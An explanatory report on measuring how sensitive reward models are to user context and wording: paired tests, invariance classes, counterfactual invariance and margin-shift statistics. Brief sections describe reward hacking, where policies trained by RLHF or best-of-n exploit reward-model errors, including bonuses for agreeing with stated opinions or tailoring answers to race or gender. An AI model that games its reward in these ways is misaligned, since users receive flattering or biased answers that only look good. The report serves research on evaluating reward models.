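# Measuring how sensitive reward models are to context and wording

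## Reward models and the idea of a paired test

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and a response, usually one written by a chatbot, and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for fitting language models to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the method's usual stages. A developer fine-tunes a language model on responses that people wrote, collects comparisons between pairs of responses, fits a reward model to those comparisons, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The method relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier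 to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

A reward model's score can depend on things that have no bearing on quality, such as a mention of the user's job, a stray sentence before the question or the choice of synonyms. It may also stay the same when the user has given a good reason for it to change. Researchers check for both problems with a paired test, in which they run the reward model on two inputs that differ in only one part and compare the scores.

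### What goes in and what comes out

A reward model takes a context c, a question x and a response y, and returns a score r(c, x, y). The context is the rest of the input besides the question and response, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), a user profile, a stated goal or earlier messages, and it can be empty. Most papers treat the context as part of the prompt and use only two symbols, but separate symbols are useful here because the tests discussed below change c and keep x fixed.

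Most reward models are converted language models. A language model turns the text it has processed so far into a long list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta) and uses a final layer to predict the next piece of text from that list. To make a reward model, a developer replaces the final layer with a small one, the reward head, which turns the list computed at the end of the response into a single score.

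A reward model converts the context, question and response into a single list of numbers. Its architecture has no separate input for the user profile, and nothing in it marks a profile as relevant or irrelevant. How the model uses context therefore depends on its training data and the language model it started from.

### Training on pairs and on ratings

The usual training method rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They supposed that every item in a contest has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score, the formula becomes

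P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(c, x, y₁) − r(c, x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that an annotator picks y₁, a margin of 1 to 73%, a margin of 2 to 88% and a margin of −2 to 12%.

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 for a margin of −2, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

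The warning follows from the formula, because adding 5 to every score changes no margin, and therefore no probability or loss. The added amount can even differ between contexts, because both responses in a training pair share the same context. Pairwise data therefore don't determine this context offset.

Some developers train on ratings instead. Annotators give each response a grade s, say from 1 to 5, and training minimises the squared error (r(c, x, y) − s)². This is ordinary regression, and it ties the score to the rating scale, so a score of 4 predicts that people would grade the response 4. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares training on ratings with training on preferences, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference, two datasets that contain the same responses with different styles of annotation. The preference version omits pairs that annotators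 could not tell apart, since a label with only two values cannot record a tie.

### Classifiers, judges and context-conditioned models

A reward model with a reward head, as described so far, is called a classifier reward model. It normally returns the same number each time it is given the same input.

A language model can also act as a judge. The developer gives it grading instructions, the question and one or more responses, and it writes a verdict, often after a critique. Researchers also call a judge trained for this purpose a generative reward model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a second distinction, between pointwise judges, which score each response, and pairwise judges, which only pick the better one. This matters for paired tests because a pairwise judge gives no score for a single response that a tester could compare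 across contexts. The tester can instead record whether the choice changes, or how the probability of answering "A" rather than "B" changes.

Many judges score in whole numbers, for instance from 1 to 10, so rounding hides small effects. Their verdicts can also differ between runs on identical input, because a language model usually samples its words at random from a probability distribution. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions the common remedy of setting the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. Otherwise a tester has to run the unchanged input several times to learn how much of an apparent effect is noise.

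The term context-conditioned reward model refers to purpose. Its developer means it to change its judgement when the context gives a reason to. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, explain why one might want this. A person who asks a question has some intent, and the words of the question reveal only part of it. Without further context, the value of a response is an average over the contexts in which somebody might have asked:

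u(x, y) = Σ p(c | x) · u(c, x, y),

where u is the value of the response to the person asking, p(c | x) is the probability of context c given the question, and the sum runs over all possible contexts.

Take the question "How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?" and two answers, "ten minutes" and "thirteen minutes". Suppose that nine in ten people who ask live near sea level, where the first answer is worth 3 and the second 2. The tenth lives high in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature and eggs take longer, so that the first answer is worth 1 and the second 3. On average "ten minutes" is worth 2.8 and "thirteen minutes" 2.1. An evaluator that knows nothing about the user should rank "ten minutes" higher by 0.7. Once the context places the user in the mountains, "thirteen minutes" should lead by 2. (Pitis and colleagues add that ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not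 aggregate people's preferences in quite this way, so the average is an ideal to compare against.)

The context can take several forms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write the score as r(x, y | z), where z is information about the user, and train with the Bradley–Terry loss, with z in both terms of the margin. Often z is a list of the user's earlier choices between responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) supplies a user profile, and the reward models in *RewardAnything* (2025) take a written principle specifying what makes a good answer. All of these fit the notation r(c, x, y), but so does an ordinary classifier with a profile pasted above the question, so we can't tell from the notation alone whether a reward model uses its context properly.

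### Policies, best-of-n and the exploitation of errors

The language model that produces the responses is the policy. During reinforcement learning the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. They measure the straying by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus β times this divergence, and the policy that maximises it exactly has a known form:

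π*(y | c, x) = π_ref(y | c, x) · exp(r(c, x, y) / β) / Z(c, x).

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(c, x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows how much an error in the reward model can matter. If the reward model scores one response 1 point too high and β is 0.5, the odds of that response relative to any accurately scored one are e², or about 7, times what they would be with the correct score. With β at 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 55.

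Best-of-n achieves a similar result without any training. The policy produces n responses to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This can also make a rare error common. If 2% of a policy's responses contain a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards, the chance that at least one response has it is 28% among 16 independent responses and 87% among 100. If the extra reward is large enough for a response with that feature to outscore the others, best-of-n returns a flawed response about that often.

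Both procedures move towards high scores, and neither can tell whether a high score reflects quality or a mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard term, reward hacking, for cases where optimisation against an imperfect reward model yields high-scoring responses of low quality. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad response that scores above the truly best one is enough to allow reward hacking. The same paper argues that milder errors can also do harm, since a bad response with a middling score may keep the policy close to it and slow real improvement.

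When a reward model's error depends on context, the resulting behaviour may too. If the model gives agreeable answers a bonus whenever the user has stated an opinion, training on such conversations rewards the policy for agreeing in them. A developer who checks the policy only on neutral questions could miss this.

### What a paired test can vary

For the egg question, the context might be "The user is a nurse" and the response might be "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." A tester can change the context, the wording of the response or its content.

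| What changes | First version | Second version | Scores to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | "The user is a nurse." | "The user is a bus driver." | r(c, x, y) and r(c′, x, y) |
| Wording | "How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?" | "For a hard yolk, how many minutes should an egg boil?" | r(c, x, y) and r(c, x̃, y) |
| Content of the response | "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." | "About two minutes, then cool it in cold water." | r(c, x, y) and r(c, x, y′) |

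When only the context changes, the response stays identical, so a difference in score cannot come from the answer. This is convenient, but whether the score should change still depends on what the context says. If the question is how long to boil an egg, changing the user's job from nurse to bus driver should leave the score the same. Replacing the job with "The user lives at 3,000 metres" should lower the score of "ten minutes". Wang and colleagues change the context more subtly by keeping the two responses being judged and swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the user's history, which reverses the recorded preferences.

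A wording test can reword the question, the response or both. In reWordBench, a benchmark by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), many edits change the prompt and both responses in a pair. Wording tests assume that the new text means the same as the old text, an assumption that context tests do not need.

When the content of a response changes, its score usually should too. For example, an answer that says a two-minute egg has a hard yolk is wrong and should score lower than a correct one. Tests that vary the response measure which of its properties raise or lower the score. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite responses with one attribute changed, such as sentiment, and estimates that attribute's effect on the score. Because rewriting tends to change other things too, the method checks for this by rewriting the text a second time to undo the first change. If the scores do not return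 to their original values, the rewriting itself has affected them.

The border between wording and content is not sharp. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) holds the prompt and the rejected response fixed and edits only the chosen response, toning down formatting, wordiness or stock phrases. It then records how far the margin moves and whether it drops below zero. Readers will disagree about whether removing wordiness changes a response's form or improves it. Because only the chosen response is edited, any useful information removed by accident counts against that response alone, a risk the paper acknowledges. From here on, this report focuses on changes to context and wording, and uses content edits mainly as a contrast.

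### Why accuracy on a fixed test set misses sensitivity

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model on pairs of responses that were not in its training data. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the better response gets the higher score. In an ordinary test set, each pair appears once, in one wording and under one context, which is often empty.

Suppose two reward models both give a pair a margin of 1 under the context in the test set. If the user's job changes, the first still gives a margin of 1, but the second gives −0.5. They have the same accuracy on the test set because it never includes the changed context. More test pairs of the same kind would not reveal this difference.

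When a test set is copied with new contexts or new wording, a reward model's judgements on the two versions need to be compared pair by pair. Comparing only the two accuracies catches a general decline but can miss a great deal of instability. For example, a reward model might rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly in each version. If the 20 errors fall on the same pairs both times, no judgement has changed. If they fall on entirely different pairs, 40 judgements have changed, but the accuracy is still 80%.

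Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the margin. If the margin falls from 3 to 0.2, the pair is still in the right order and accuracy doesn't change. But in best-of-n, the response is ranked against many others, so a drop that large could easily move it out of first place.

Adding a user profile to every test item does not by itself show whether a context-conditioned reward model uses the profile. If the response that suits the profile is also the one that most people would choose, a model that ignores the profile will still do well. Pitis and colleagues therefore designed a dataset in which every context attached to a pair of responses has an alternative context that reverses the preference. A reward model whose ranking ignores the context will choose the same response both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right.

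## Which changes of context or wording should leave a judgement unchanged

Before running a paired test, the tester has to decide whether the two inputs deserve the same judgement. A tester who wrongly decides that they do will count sensible behaviour as an error. Suppose a tester replaces "The user is a patient" with "The user is a doctor" and treats any change in score as a fault. That is reasonable if the question is how to boil an egg, but if it is about a blood test, the same answer may be more useful to one of them than to the other.

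### Four classes of change

For two responses to the same question, m is the margin between them before a change of context or wording, and m′ is the margin after it. These changes fall into four classes.

| Class | What should happen to the margin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | m′ equals m | A request for cooking instructions mentions a black user in one version and a white user in the other. |
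| Ranking-preserving | m′ has the same sign as m but may differ in size | Both responses gain quotation marks at each end. |
| Graded | m′ moves in a predicted direction and may or may not change sign | The context adds that the user has studied the subject. |
| Reversing | m′ has the opposite sign to m | The context moves the user from sea level to the mountains. |

The cooking example comes from Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's stated race or gender. When the difference is irrelevant, they want both users to get the same advice, with the same depth and tone and the same assumptions about their ability, though names and pronouns may differ. The table states the condition for the margin because pairwise training does not determine the context offset.

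Wu and colleagues would ideally like reward models to give similar scores to inputs with the same meaning. But wrapping a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning and arguably worsens its style, which would justify a lower score. They therefore make the same edit to both responses being compared and require only that the model still ranks them in the same order. This assumes that the edit harms both responses equally, which may not be true. For example, if one piece of code is better mainly because its variable names are readable, shortening every name in both pieces removes its advantage.

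When a change of context should shift a judgement by degrees, a tester can predict the direction of the shift but not its size. Suppose that an answer full of technical terms scores 1 point lower than a plain one when the user is unknown. If the user has a degree in the subject, the technical answer should do better relative to the plain one. The gap might narrow to 0.3, or the technical answer might score higher.

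In the egg question from the previous section, moving from sea level to the mountains should reverse the judgement. "Ten minutes" scores 1 higher than "thirteen minutes" at sea level and should score 2 lower in the mountains.

Medical questions are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks what a raised potassium level means. One answer lists causes, signs on a heart tracing and treatment thresholds in clinical shorthand. The other explains in plain words that high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm and advises calling a doctor today. The clinical answer should score higher when the user is a doctor than when the user is a patient, but some patients want the detail, so it is safer to predict a shift in the scores than a reversal of the ranking. If the plain answer claimed that high potassium is harmless, the clinical answer should score higher for both users. How to classify a change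 therefore depends on the two responses as well as on the change itself. A reward model also can't verify that someone is a doctor, so a developer might reasonably limit how much that claim affects the score.

### Where these tests come from

Researchers tested language software this way before reward models were common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, which borrows from software engineering to test language models. In its invariance tests, a tester makes an edit that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. In its directional expectation tests, the edit should shift the output in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

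Neither kind of test needs a correct answer for the original input, because the tester only compares two outputs. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment model in late 2019, changing place names altered its prediction in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase raised the predicted sentiment by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets, a forerunner of reversing changes. A dataset's creators make small edits to its test items that usually change the correct answer. For example, they might change "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" in a caption that correctly describes two dogs face to face. A model passes only if it answers every item in the set correctly. Across ten datasets, accuracy fell by up to 25% on the edited items.

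Gardner and colleagues want experts to write the edits, because automating edits that reliably change the correct answer would already require understanding the task. For many of the datasets, about a person-week of work produced roughly 1,000 items. They also point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is right, since nobody can label every possible edit. The same limit applies to invariance tests.

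The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues argue that many, perhaps most, preference comparisons in reward modelling ask annotators for non-basic judgements, which should change when the relevant circumstances do. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer about etiquette may depend on where the user lives. Pitis and colleagues connect this dependence on context to the low agreement between annotators, who in some studies choose the same response only about 65% of the time.

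For an invariance test to be fair, a judgement only has to hold across the contexts in the test, even if it isn't basic in Sen's full sense. For example, "Ten minutes is better than thirteen" is non-basic because altitude can reverse it, but it should hold under any change of job.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, such as the user's gender. Let X(z) be the input that one would have seen if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

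f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. For a reward model, X is the context, question and response together, and f is the score.

The definition is demanding because an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z doesn't affect. Veitch and colleagues divide the rest into a part that has no influence on the correct label and a part that does.

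A test that only replaces "patient" with "doctor" changes the user's stated profession but not the phrasing of the question. A real doctor would probably phrase the potassium question differently from a patient, perhaps adding kidney results. A reward model could pass the test and still react to questions that sound as if a doctor wrote them.

Someone who has only ordinary data, with one version of each input, can't check the definition directly. They can look for a statistical sign of invariance, but the right sign depends on what causes what:

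- Sometimes the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful. If a hidden common cause also links Z to the label, an invariant predictor's output must be statistically independent of Z.
- Sometimes the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating. The output must then be independent of Z among items with the same label.

Preference data look more like the first case, since annotators read the responses before they choose. Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, training with the wrong condition made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than they were without it.

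A paired test avoids this problem because the tester creates both versions. Creating them is easy when they differ in a sentence about the user's job, but much harder when they differ in some properties of a response. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of cutting a response to half its length while changing nothing else. It therefore uses an independence condition to train reward models instead, and acknowledges that this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

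Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to the analyst, who has to judge for each application which dependencies are illegitimate.

### Should a score depend on who the user is?

One possible answer is that it never should. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reward model's score should estimate how good a response is as an answer to the question.
2. How good a response is depends on whether it is correct, complete and clear.
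3. Who is asking makes no difference to any of these.
4. Therefore the score should not depend on who is asking.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, support this with an analogy. Several evaluators assess a professor's supportive reply to an anxious student. If one rewards the professor for it and another penalises it, the evaluators are reacting to the student and not to the teaching. (They report that reward models disagree in this way about identical responses.)

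Demir and colleagues offer evidence that this dependence can affect training. They took prompts where race and gender should be irrelevant and responses that mentioned neither, and scored each response under both versions of its prompt. A Skywork reward model scored the same response about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white or male person. Training that compares responses only within a prompt would cancel a constant difference like this. But responses also scored higher under the version of the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Such training would not cancel this bonus, which rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the group.

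Premise 3 is the weak point. A child may not understand an explanation that is clear to a chemist, and "thirteen minutes" is correct for one cook and wrong for another. As the previous section explained, an evaluator that knows nothing about the user can only estimate an average across users.

There is also the practical objection that a reward that doesn't depend on the user can't train a policy to adapt to the user. By the formula for the best policy in the previous section, training multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ in any context by e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β). If the reward doesn't depend on the user, this factor is the same for everyone.

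Suppose such a reward puts "ten minutes" ahead by 0.7, the average over all users, and β is 0.1. The factor is then e⁷, or about 1,100. Suppose also that the starting model, given that the user lives in the mountains, outputs "thirteen minutes" nine times in ten. After training, the best policy would output "ten minutes" for the same user about 99% of the time. Training would therefore remove almost all of the model's existing adaptation to where the user lives.

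A defender of user-blind scoring can reply that judgements of quality should stay the same across users, but judgements of fit need not. Harry and colleagues compare this to a skilled professor who gives anxious and confident students the same information but changes the framing and tone. A test could then require a stable judgement when two responses differ in accuracy and allow it to change when they differ in tone or difficulty. This rule fails in the egg example, where the user's location determines which information is right. It also doesn't settle what counts as fit. Adjusting tone to a student's anxiety may be kind, but Demir and colleagues treat a change of tone as a failure when only the person's race or gender has changed.

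A narrower answer is to require invariance only for listed attributes, and only on questions where they don't matter. Both conditions are necessary, because the same attribute can be irrelevant to one question and decisive for another. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They tested ten language models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire when treating groups differently is correct.

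Demir and colleagues follow the narrower approach. They label a pair dependent when the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, for instance because it alters a health risk or which people the answer must list. They label it agnostic when a tailored and a general answer are both reasonable, as with advice before a blind date. They label the remaining pairs invariant.

| Source of the prompts | Invariant | Dependent | Agnostic |
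|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 881 | 87 | 176 |
| Anthropic Helpful Base (general requests) | 575 | 161 | 213 |
| HelpSteer2 (general requests) | 281 | 49 | 77 |
| Wikidata People (public figures) | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| All | 1,737 | 379 | 466 |

Even among the health questions, 77% of the pairs count as invariant. This is partly because the labelling rules treat positively framed requests as invariant by default and require a dependent label to cite the specific content that differs. The paper calls the underlying value judgements contestable. Still, such a rule is easier to defend than ignoring the user entirely, because critics can dispute each exception on its stated grounds. The rule does not settle how to treat attributes that nobody has listed, such as occupation or mood.

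### Checking a presumed invariance

The most direct way to check whether a change should leave a judgement unchanged is to ask people. One group judges a pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, under the first context, another group judges the same pair under the second, and the tester compares how often each group prefers y₁. Separate groups keep participants from noticing the change and guessing its purpose.

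The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would refute the assumption that the judgement stays the same, and then collect enough judgements to detect it. If 60% of people prefer y₁ in both contexts, the difference measured with 100 independent judgements per context has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out a real shift of 10 points. With 1,000 judgements per context, the margin falls to about 4 points.

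Presumed reversals need less data to check because the expected effect is large. Pitis and colleagues ran a blind check on 100 samples from their preference reversal data. People agreed with the intended preference 97% of the time when the context was a short criterion and 95% when it was a scenario. However, the dataset's creators had avoided ambiguous cases, so these rates don't carry over to contexts taken from real conversations.

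Human judgements are expensive, so many researchers use automatic checks instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, assigned the labels in the table above, following a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with experts. For several kinds of edit, Wu and colleagues required the old and new text to score at least 0.7 for similarity on a separate model that compares sentences. A threshold like this catches garbled text, but it can miss a change to a crucial number if the sentences are otherwise similar.

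*DynaCF* counts only valid edited responses and assigns a sensitivity of zero to pairs that have none. Using this sensitivity as a measurement would require excluding those pairs, because otherwise untested cases would count as perfectly stable.

An edit that achieves its purpose may also change other things, so *RATE* rewrites each text twice and compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. One of its experiments measured whether a reward model's score depends on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which presumably shouldn't matter. The experimenters added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, the language model that did the rewriting, corrected the typos without being asked.

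One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, so a simple comparison gives the opening vowel an effect of −2 points. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions were free of typos, and comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the error of the simple comparison grew as the experimenters added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

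The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the score adds to that of the attribute under study. If GPT-4o corrected more typos when making a review positive than when making it negative, the effects of these corrections would not cancel out. There is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so somebody still has to read the rewrites. *RATE* applied the method to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of response length than a plain comparison of long and short responses had suggested. It concludes that the models' reputed preference for length may be mostly an artefact of the evaluation.

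Context tests should put both versions through the same process. If a tester compares a prompt that has a user profile with one that has none, they can't separate the effect of the profile's content from the effect of adding text. When a prompt doesn't mention race or gender, Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a short description to both versions and varying only the attribute.

### Models that are too invariant

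A useless reward model that gave every response the same score would pass every test that only requires scores or margins to stay the same. Real models can have a milder form of this fault. Pitis and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored an added context even when it plainly called for a different judgement.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already shown, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, that image-recognition networks could be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. The researchers could alter what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal activations. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that training can cause this insensitivity. Networks trained to ignore small changes to handwritten digits also ignored some changes that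 turned one digit into another.

In theory, counterfactual invariance can also require a system to ignore useful information. Veitch and colleagues consider a system that predicts how helpful readers will find a product review and must be invariant to the review's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Because the extra detail results from the sentiment, the system has to ignore it, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere the system will run.

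*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that some excessive invariance in language models comes from a shortcut. A model may be able to recognise a relevant difference between groups but still default to equal treatment, because it is hard to identify the difference and work out its consequences in one step. Separating the two steps improved results on four benchmarks with ten models. This fits the explanation, although splitting a difficult task into steps may also help for other reasons.

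Greater stability can also come with lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model normally and another to give similar scores to paraphrases. On safety questions, edits to the input reduced the normal model's accuracy from 84.6% to 75.3%. The second model's accuracy fell less, from 78.9% to 73.1%, but was lower both before and after the edits.

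## Turning a change in score into a comparable number

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the same question. Without a user profile, response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. When a tester adds a profile above the question, the scores fall to 0.8 and −0.6. A's lead over B grows from 1.0 to 1.4, so by the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that an annotator prefers A rises from 0.73 to 0.80. Taken alone, the drops of 1.2 for A and 1.6 for B would look like a penalty for this kind of user.

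The fall of 1.2 may not mean anything, depending on how the developer trained the reward model. If the training data were pairs, we can't tell from them whether it does. The 0.4 increase in the margin has a firmer basis, but its size is hard to judge without knowing how much the model's scores vary. It would be large for a model whose scores rarely differ by more than 0.5 and negligible for one whose scores range over 20 points.

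### What pairwise training leaves open

As the first section explained, pairwise training can't detect an amount added to every score under one context. Let b(c, x) be any such amount, and define a second reward model r̃(c, x, y) = r(c, x, y) + b(c, x). Both models have the same margins and therefore the same training loss. The score shift of a single response, however, becomes

r̃(c′, x, y) − r̃(c, x, y) = r(c′, x, y) − r(c, x, y) + b(c′, x) − b(c, x).

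Because b is arbitrary, the last two terms can add up to any number. In the example, b could be 0 without the profile and 3 with it. With the profile, A would then score 3.8 and B 2.4, and the apparent penalty would become a bonus of 1.8 for A and 1.4 for B. The training loss would not change, and A would still lead by 1.4.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train language models from preferences without a separate reward model. It calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. The result about the best policy affects what a test can predict about training.

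Collecting more pairs doesn't determine b. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what a method could recover from unlimited data. They group together all reward functions that would have produced the same data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use of the learned reward if every function in the group gives the same result. By this standard, ambiguity about b is harmless when ranking responses under one context, but not when comparing one response's score across two contexts.

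Comparisons that cross contexts would reduce the ambiguity. In one of the cases Skalse and colleagues analyse, evaluators compare whole sequences of behaviour that may begin from different starting points. The data then determine the total reward of every sequence that can occur, except for one constant common to all. If we treat the context and question as the starting point, ordinary preference data contain only comparisons between sequences with the same start, so a separate constant remains undetermined for each start.

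*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons across prompts. It argues that these can improve annotation, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. For a context test, an annotator might judge whether one answer serves a doctor better than another answer serves a patient. The difference b(c, x) − b(c′, x) would then enter the loss and training would constrain it, but this is an awkward judgement to ask for.

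Preference data determine the margin between two scores better than the level of either score. Skalse and colleagues explain that noisy choices carry more information than perfect ones. If annotators choose y₁ over y₂ 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a margin of 1, whereas annotators who always chose the better response would reveal only the order. Recovering the margin this way requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and each pair to appear many times. Real datasets often contain one label per pair, so two reward models can learn nearly the same rankings with margins of very different sizes. Comparing context effects across models therefore requires removing the offset and then putting the remaining differences on a common scale.

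### The margin shift

For n responses to one question, let s_j = r(c′, x, y_j) − r(c, x, y_j) be the score shift of response j, and let s̄ be the average of these shifts. Each shift then splits into two parts:

s_j = s̄ + (s_j − s̄).

The average s̄ estimates the context offset, and the remainder is the response-specific part. The example works out as follows.

| | No profile | Profile | Score shift | Estimated offset | Response-specific part |
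|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Response B | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Margin (A − B) | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

The bottom row contains the margin shift, which is a difference of differences:

m′ − m = [r(c′, x, y₁) − r(c′, x, y₂)] − [r(c, x, y₁) − r(c, x, y₂)] = s₁ − s₂.

Adding b(c, x) to every score changes s₁ and s₂ by the same amount, so the margin shift stays at 0.4 whatever b is. For this reason, Pitis and colleagues compare margins rather than scores. Demir and colleagues found a bonus for responses scored under the version of the prompt that had produced them. This bonus is also a difference of differences, so it remains in a comparison within one prompt.

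A test with one response per question can't separate the offset from any response-specific effect. Harry and colleagues scored a single reference answer to each of 127 questions, once without a profile and once with each of six psychological profiles, so their score shifts mix the two.

Averaging margin shifts over many pairs requires a rule for which response comes first, because swapping y₁ and y₂ reverses the sign. A tester can put first the response that annotators preferred, or the one with a property of interest, such as technical vocabulary. Putting first the response that the reward model scored higher without the profile is a mistake. If margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both contexts, and their correlation across contexts is 0.9, that response leads by 0.80 on average without the profile and by 0.72 with it. This decline is regression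 to the mean and doesn't show that the profile narrows margins. A tester who ordered the responses by their scores with the profile would find the same decline after removing it.

If no sensible rule exists, the tester can report the typical size of a margin shift without its sign. The root mean square of the margin shifts over all pairs of responses to a question equals √2 times the standard deviation of the score shifts (with n − 1 in the denominator). In the example, the score shifts of −1.2 and −1.6 have a standard deviation of 0.283, so the typical margin shift is √2 × 0.283, or 0.4.

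Removing the offset can also hide a real effect of the context. Suppose that every sampled answer to the egg question amounts to "about ten minutes". Moving the user to the mountains makes them all wrong, so it would be sensible for a reward model to lower all their scores by 2 points, but the margin shift would be zero. The tester can avoid this by including at least one response that suits each context, such as "thirteen minutes" for the mountains.

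### When the level of a score has a meaning

Training on ratings ties scores to a scale. For n responses to one prompt, let e_j = r_j − h_j be the difference between the score of response j and its human rating. With bars for averages, the mean squared error splits into two terms:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

Like a pairwise loss, the first term depends only on how the responses compare with one another. The second term penalises any gap between the average score and the average rating, so adding a constant to all the scores usually raises the loss.

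In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested what the second term contributes. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned from the correct average ratings, another from averages shuffled among the prompts, and a third was trained without the term. They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the correct version had a mean rating 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without the term. But the version without the term was slightly more accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so an ordinary pairwise benchmark would have favoured it even though its score levels were less useful for selecting from the pool.

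Such a score could support the claim that a response is worse for one user than for another, but only if people rated responses for both kinds of user. Ratings collected without user profiles still don't determine how adding a profile should change the score.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on signs of satisfaction in real conversations instead. A language model classified what users wrote after each response, and four of the categories became grades: explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model estimates the probability that the grade exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is the expected grade,

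R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

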